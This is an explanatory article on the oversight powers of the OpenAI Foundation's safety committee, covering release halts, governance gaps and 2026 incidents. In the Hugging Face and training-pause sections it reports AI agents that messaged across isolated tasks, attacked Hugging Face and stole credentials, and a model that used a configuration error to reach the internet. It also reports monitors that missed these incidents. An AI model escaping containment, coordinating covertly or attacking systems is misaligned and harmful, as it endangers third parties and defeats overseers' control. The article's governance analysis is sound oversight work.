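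Critics disagreed about the value of these commitments. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the committee's halting power and the mission-only rule the restructuring's two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim fit the public evidence in October 2025, but Kolter's testimony in May 2026 weakened it.

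Because Kolter does not sit on the company's board, he owes no duty to its shareholders, which should make it easier for him to delay a profitable product. But he also cannot vote there on the budget or on whether Altman keeps his job. As a Foundation director, he can vote to appoint or remove the company's directors, but before Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's ten directors would have been voting on their own seats.

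OpenAI promised to reduce this overlap within a year. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still had only one, and that the two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Christiano's appointment brought the number to two about a month before the deadline. It is less certain that the appointment also satisfied California, whose agreement calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. On a strict reading, this means someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

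### How the committee would stop a release

OpenAI's published rules and its agreements with the attorneys general together describe five steps:

1. Staff test a new model, and a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards.
2. OpenAI's senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations.
3. The leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests if the release is a major one.
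4. The committee accepts the plan, asks for more evidence, requires further safeguards, or halts the release.
5. The company has to comply under its contract with the Foundation.

The first two steps come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling its most dangerous capabilities. Under these rules the committee "provides oversight" of the leadership's decisions, which sounds weaker than the right to halt a release. OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025, before it made its promises to the attorneys general, and by September 2026 it had still not added the committee's stronger powers, according to Not For Private Gain. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). An employee who read only the framework could reasonably conclude that Altman's team has the final say.

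Neither agreement gives Altman or the company's board the power to overrule the committee. But the Foundation's full board created the committee's powers by resolution and could presumably change them the same way. It would have to notify California first, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period for this and gives the attorney general no veto. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice, however, before it agrees to a change of control of the company. The full board could also replace the committee's members, which might make changing its powers unnecessary. The agreements guarantee Kolter the chair only at the start.

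Such a move would be conspicuous, and the directors would have to explain to two attorneys general how it served the mission. A less visible way to bypass the committee would be to keep a decision from reaching it. The committee's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets that phrase. The committee is briefed on "major" releases, but in practice management probably decides which ones qualify. A partner's small trial, like Microsoft's in India, could again go unmentioned.

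### The releases it delayed

O'Brien asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. But on 12 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

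Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. He was testifying for OpenAI, which wanted the jury to believe that the charity still controlled the business. But he gave a specific number, and people at the company would know if it was wrong. Not For Private Gain, one of OpenAI's most persistent critics, accepts his testimony and finds it encouraging.

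The public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted, or what worried the committee, so it is hard to interpret the lack of resistance. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, both in court and to O'Brien, although the agreements allow the committee to require them. He may have said "request" out of politeness. A refusal by management would be a harder test of the committee's power, but by his account there had not been one.

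### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure involved models it had not released. In May 2026 its staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks, which should have been isolated from one another, were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. The staff did not understand what this meant. Not For Private Gain has pieced together what followed from the disclosures of OpenAI and others:

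- 27 June: OpenAI's responders trace suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advise that stopping it "was not required".
- 4 July: The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it and resumes the tests three days later.
- Mid-July: About 700 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and steal internal credentials.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI realises only afterwards that its own models were responsible.
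- 21 July: OpenAI publicly acknowledges its part.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, so it is not publicly known whether its members overlooked them or were unaware of them.

The attack exposed a gap in the committee's design. Under the process OpenAI described in 2024, a model reaches the committee when it is nearly ready for release, but these models did their damage during testing. The committee's remit includes "model development", so its members were entitled to ask about the tests, but they would have needed to know what to ask. OpenAI had systems that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it later admitted that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Kolter or Christiano might well have asked whether the monitoring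 covered tests as well as products. Nakasone might have asked what else the agents could reach from a compromised server. Most of the 2023 directors would have been less likely to think of either question.

### The training pauses

OpenAI slowed its training twice in the following months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the first slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development as well as at release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety work. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest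 training run on 28 August.

Within weeks, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed by 24 October, when the newspaper published its report.

It is unclear whether the committee ordered the September pause, approved it, or heard about it afterwards. It is also unclear who decided that training could resume. Because Kolter treats the committee's proceedings as confidential, the committee could have played a large part without the public knowing, so the pause is not evidence for or against it.

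The pause raises the question of whether Kolter's committee has the legal power to stop a training run or can only advise against it. The agreements explicitly allow the committee to halt "the release of models or AI systems", but training a model is not releasing it. The committee's broader right to approve actions relating to safety and security might cover training too, since it oversees development. Only the unpublished contract could settle this. The 2026 incidents made the question more urgent than it seemed in 2025, when both attorneys general wrote mainly about releases.

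OpenAI's new procedures could give the committee more to inspect. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally these would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. Christiano and Kolter are well qualified to find flaws in such an argument, whereas a director with only corporate experience would mostly have to trust its conclusion.

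In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments and tests in which the company's strongest models tried to escape them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These claims are specific enough that a committee could check them by asking for the test results and a record of every stop.

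### Whether the committee can learn what the 2023 board could not

The 2023 directors found out many things by accident. The committee has better access because management has to bring it every major release, its members meet the safety teams without waiting for someone to approach them, and Kolter can sit in on the company's board meetings. A launch like ChatGPT's should no longer surprise the directors.

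The approval right may help more than any of these. When Toner asked for documents about GPT-4 in 2022, OpenAI did not have to delay the features at issue until she received them. Kolter's committee can hold a release until it gets the data it requests before its final review, and his testimony suggests that this has happened many times. Managers who want to launch a product therefore have a reason to answer quickly. They could still give a false answer, but Kolter is able to interpret the test results himself.

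However, the agreements automatically entitle him only to the information that the company's directors receive. If management keeps something from them, he would have to know enough to ask for it. In the Hugging Face case, managers did not know for a week that OpenAI's models were behind the attack, so they could not have told the committee during that time even if they had wanted to.

The committee's members are all part-time directors, but employees working for it could follow such events from day to day. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin and four others signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had, however,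 hired people to run its grantmaking.

The company may not be to blame for this. Under the California agreement, it must give the Foundation the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement. The directors could therefore insist on staff for the committee. Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see the need. When a lawyer asked him at the trial whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That was a reasonable answer about research, but someone still has to check the company's work.

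A single engineer who worked for the committee and could read OpenAI's incident reports might have seen on 27 June that the responders were letting the test continue, and could have called Kolter that day, more than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
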